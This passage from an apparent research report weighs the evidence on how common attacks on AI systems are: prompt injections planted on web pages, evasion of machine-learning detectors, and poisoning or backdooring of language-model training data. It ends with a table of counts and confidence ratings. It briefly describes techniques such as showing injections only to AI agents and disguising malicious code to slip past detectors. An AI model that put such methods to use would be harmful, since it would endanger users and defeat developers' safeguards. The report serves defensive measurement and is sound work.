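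The scan undercounts because it could detect only instructions that resembled known English phrases and could not reach pages behind a login. It can also miss attackers who show the instructions to AI agents but send crawlers a clean page. There is no comparable public archive of email, so the scan provides little evidence about how common attacks like EchoLeak are.

Injections on the web may be increasing, but the evidence is limited. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, based on a similar search of several editions of Common Crawl, but gives no absolute numbers. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to steal data and 157 to make an AI run harmful commands. A 32% rise from that total of 170 would add about 54.

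Google's analysts found few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Many of the destructive examples looked like pranks or experiments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

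Many of the injections are also old. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive and found that 5,672 of the pages already contained an injection a year before. On that evidence, the number of injections on these pages grew by at most 70% in a year. Google's analysts expect faster growth as agents become able to do more and so become more worthwhile targets. That forecast is reasonable, but the web scans don't yet show faster growth.

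### Evasion has no good total

Attackers constantly try to get past automated detectors, but the available counts rarely separate attacks on machine-learning detectors from attacks on other kinds. In Anthropic's sample, 64.7% of the accounts had used Claude to disguise files, for example by encoding malicious code so that security software would not recognise it. The same disguises work against hand-written rules, so not all of these accounts can be counted as attacking machine-learning detectors.

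The largest count specific to AI is of 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks. The company presumably noticed nearly all of them because they failed. The count shows that crude evasion can be routine where money is at stake, but it is six years old and comes from one company.

The only count of attacks that use changes computed from a model's gradient comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who found none in the AI Incident Database. Its press reports would miss attacks that succeeded unnoticed, so attackers' preference for easier tricks is better evidence that these attacks are rare.

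### Poisoning: routine on platforms, unconfirmed in commercial LLMs

A single figure for "data poisoning" would be misleading, because it would combine fake reviews with corrupted language models.

People routinely manipulate live systems, as the false reports to Gmail and the trade in fake engagement show. Platforms have the best data on how often this happens, but the number of accounts they remove depends as much on their own enforcement as on the attackers' activity. An accurate count of fake accounts would still not show how many of them changed what a system learned.

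For commercial LLMs, the best-known suspected case, the Pravda network, remains unconfirmed.

The prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted on web pages are in an archive that developers use for training. The most common template appears on 2,722 pages, more than ten times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in an experiment. This doesn't show that any real model has a backdoor, because the experiment paired a trigger with the same kind of response every time, which these pages don't do, and the software that prepares training data discards much of the hidden text.

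The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. A developer who found a backdoor would have commercial reasons to fix it quietly, and an attacker who planted one would want to keep it secret until it was useful.

### The counts side by side

The confidence column rates how well each count supports a claim about the frequency of that kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Best count | Source | Main bias | Confidence |
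|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and phishing with AI | 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses in 2025 | FBI | Victims seldom see AI use, and the label covers any mention of AI | High that it is common, low for the share |
| Hacking with AI | 832 banned accounts in a year at one provider | Guru and colleagues | Includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail | High that it is common, low for the total |
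| Influence campaigns with AI | About 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media | International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI-written text is hard to recognise | Low |
| Prompt injection on public web pages | 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, very few of them aimed at theft | Khodayari and colleagues | Finds only known English phrases on open pages | Fairly high for the open web |
| Prompt injection through email and other private channels | No usable total | Individual cases | Attempts sit in private systems | Very low |
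| Evasion by crude tricks | 80,000 attempts on one identity service in half a year | Vassilev and colleagues | One company in 2020 | High that it is common, low for the rate |
| Evasion by computed changes | No real case in a 2022 search | Apruzzese and colleagues | Successful attacks look harmless | Moderate that it is rare |
| Manipulation of live systems with false feedback | At least four large attempts on Gmail's filter in a few months | Bursztein | One operator, and old data | High that it is common, low for its effect |
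| Poisoning of a commercial LLM's training data | No usable count, and the best-known suspected case is unconfirmed | Studies of the Pravda network | Successful poisoning is hard to detect | Low |
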